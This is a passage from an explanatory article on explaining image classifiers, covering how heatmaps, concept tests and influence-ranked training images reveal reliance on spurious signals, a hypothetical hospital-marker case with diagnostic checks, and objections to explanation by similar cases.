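The study compared explanations from the two kinds of network using images with and without the signal. Heatmaps could show that a network relied on a visible tag, but only for images that contained one. They often highlighted the tag even when the network ignored it, and they did not reliably reveal reliance on blur. A method that tests named concepts detected the tag and the stripes when someone tested for them, but had difficulty detecting blur.

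The third kind of explanation ranked training images by influence functions. For all three signals, when the test image contained the signal, more of the top-ranked images also contained it if the network was spurious than if it was not. The ranking therefore responded to the real cause. But Adebayo and colleagues warn that it could give "illusory confidence". Training images with the signal all belong to one class, so a list full of them has consistent labels and does well on the same-class test. To detect the problem, a reviewer has to choose a test image that contains the signal and then notice that the retrieved images share it.

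In a further experiment, 200 people rated whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
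|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When people saw ranked training images, the median rating was 3 in every condition. Without a warning, these images lowered the ratings of the spurious and normal models equally, by one point, so they made people more cautious but didn't help them tell the models apart. Only people who had both a warning and the named concepts clearly rejected the spurious model.

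The experiment ranked examples using influence functions and did not test nearest neighbours. But a reviewer looking at nearest neighbours would also have to spot the signal among everything else they share with the input. Some signals are hard to see, as in subliminal learning. Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip-fracture detection network that relied on scanner type.

### A hospital marker

A made-up case shows how a sensible reviewer could be misled. Suppose two hospitals each supply 500 scans to a training set. Hospital A treats severe cases, so 450 of its scans show a disease, compared with 50 of hospital B's. All of A's scans have a small marker in one corner, and none of B's do. A network could classify 900 of the 1,000 scans correctly using only the marker, by calling marked scans diseased and unmarked scans disease-free.

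The network labels a new scan from hospital A as diseased. The scan shows a lesion, and so do the three nearest training scans with that label, which also come from hospital A. The reviewer knows that the disease causes lesions and concludes that the network found the lesion, and nothing in the displayed scans contradicts this. The diagnosis is correct, but the network would also give it to a healthy patient at hospital A.

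Allowing neighbours with any label might not help. If the network responds only to the marker, its neighbours are effectively random scans from A, and there is a 73% chance that all three show the disease. The table lists some checks and the result expected from each if the network used only the marker or only the lesion.

| Check | Network uses the marker | Network uses the lesion |
|---|---|---|
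| Find the nearest scans labelled healthy | Scans from A with no lesion, about as close as the diseased ones | Scans from either hospital with marks like a lesion |
| Cover the marker | Answer changes to healthy | Still diseased |
| Cover the lesion | Still diseased | Answer changes to healthy |
| Add the marker to a healthy scan from B | Answer changes to diseased | Still healthy |
| Delete the three neighbours and retrain | Still diseased | Still diseased |
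| Cover every marker, retrain, and test healthy scans from A | Answers change from diseased to healthy | Still healthy |

The easiest check is to look for neighbours with the other label, which the reviewer can do without suspecting the marker. If healthy scans without a lesion are as close as diseased scans with one, the lesion can't affect the distance much. In a network that has undergone neural collapse, though, this check may fail on training scans because the two labels form separate clusters.

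Covering or adding the marker gives more direct evidence, as cropping out the ball did for the photograph labelled "basketball". Adding it to many scans from B would give a spurious score. But someone has to think of the marker first, and a covered patch may affect the network simply because it looks unusual. Covering an equal area of skin or background elsewhere in the scan would help rule this out.

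Deleting the three neighbours is no use here, because 447 other diseased scans with the marker remain. Retraining is informative only if the link between marker and disease is first broken throughout the data. Being sure of the difference would also require training several networks on the original data and several on the altered data.

A reviewer with no specific suspicion can still compare accuracy across hospitals and diagnoses. On the training scans, the network that uses the marker misclassifies all 50 healthy patients at hospital A and all 50 diseased patients at hospital B, and classifies everyone else correctly.

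### The case against case-based explanation

Besides his objection that explanations by similar cases misdescribe any classifier unlike k-NN, Dodge gives four reasons to avoid them.

People seem to dislike explanations that cite similar cases. Binns and colleagues compared four kinds of written explanation for decisions about matters such as loans and insurance, and people tended to see the process as less fair when the explanation cited a similar case. A study by Dodge and colleagues on predictions of reoffending had a similar result. In an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, examples persuaded people to follow advice even when it was wrong, without improving their decisions.

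Ford and colleagues point out that the reoffending study gave only statistics about identical defendants, whereas most studies show individual cases. Disliking an explanation can also be a sign that it works. One participant objected that there were only 22 identical people and that barely half of them had reoffended. That is a good reason to distrust the prediction, and the participant learned it from the explanation.

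Dodge's second reason is that distance is a poor guide to meaning. A small change to an input can reverse the decision near a boundary and have no effect far from one. The nearest examples also depend on which features the data includes. Suppose an input is at (0, 0) and three training examples are at (2, 2), (3, 1) and (1, 4). The nearest is (2, 2) with both features, (3, 1) without the first, and (1, 4) without the second. An insurer that records driving history but not alcohol consumption may therefore show a customer someone who differs in a way that matters. Measuring distance in a network's own layers can help with the first problem, because training adapts those layers to the task, but it can't supply a feature that nobody recorded.

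The third reason is that a few examples are weak evidence for a strong claim. They show cases similar to the one being decided but don't justify the decision, and sometimes most of the similar cases contradict it. One response is to find neighbours that match the network more faithfully. The doctoral thesis *Explaining Artificial Neural Networks With Post-Hoc Explanation-By-Example* (2022) reports a method that does this better than competing methods. It also confirms that seeing neighbours makes errors seem less incorrect to people, so a closer match doesn't remove the risk to users. A closer match also doesn't show that the network makes its decisions by comparing cases.

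Another response is to claim less for the examples. Design guidance from Microsoft recommends similar examples when users want to understand a system's logic or why it took a particular action. Dodge's objection applies most strongly to this use. It is much weaker when the examples are meant to reveal mislabelled data or to show that the model was wrong about similar cases.

Dodge prefers explanations that relate the input to the decision boundary, such as a statement that the prediction would have been different if the defendant had been in their thirties. These explanations show how changing the input would affect the prediction, which neighbours do not. Covering the marker on a scan does this for an image. Such explanations also avoid his fourth objection, that showing neighbours requires access to the training data and permission to reveal it. A few details such as birth date, gender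 and location may identify a person even without a name.
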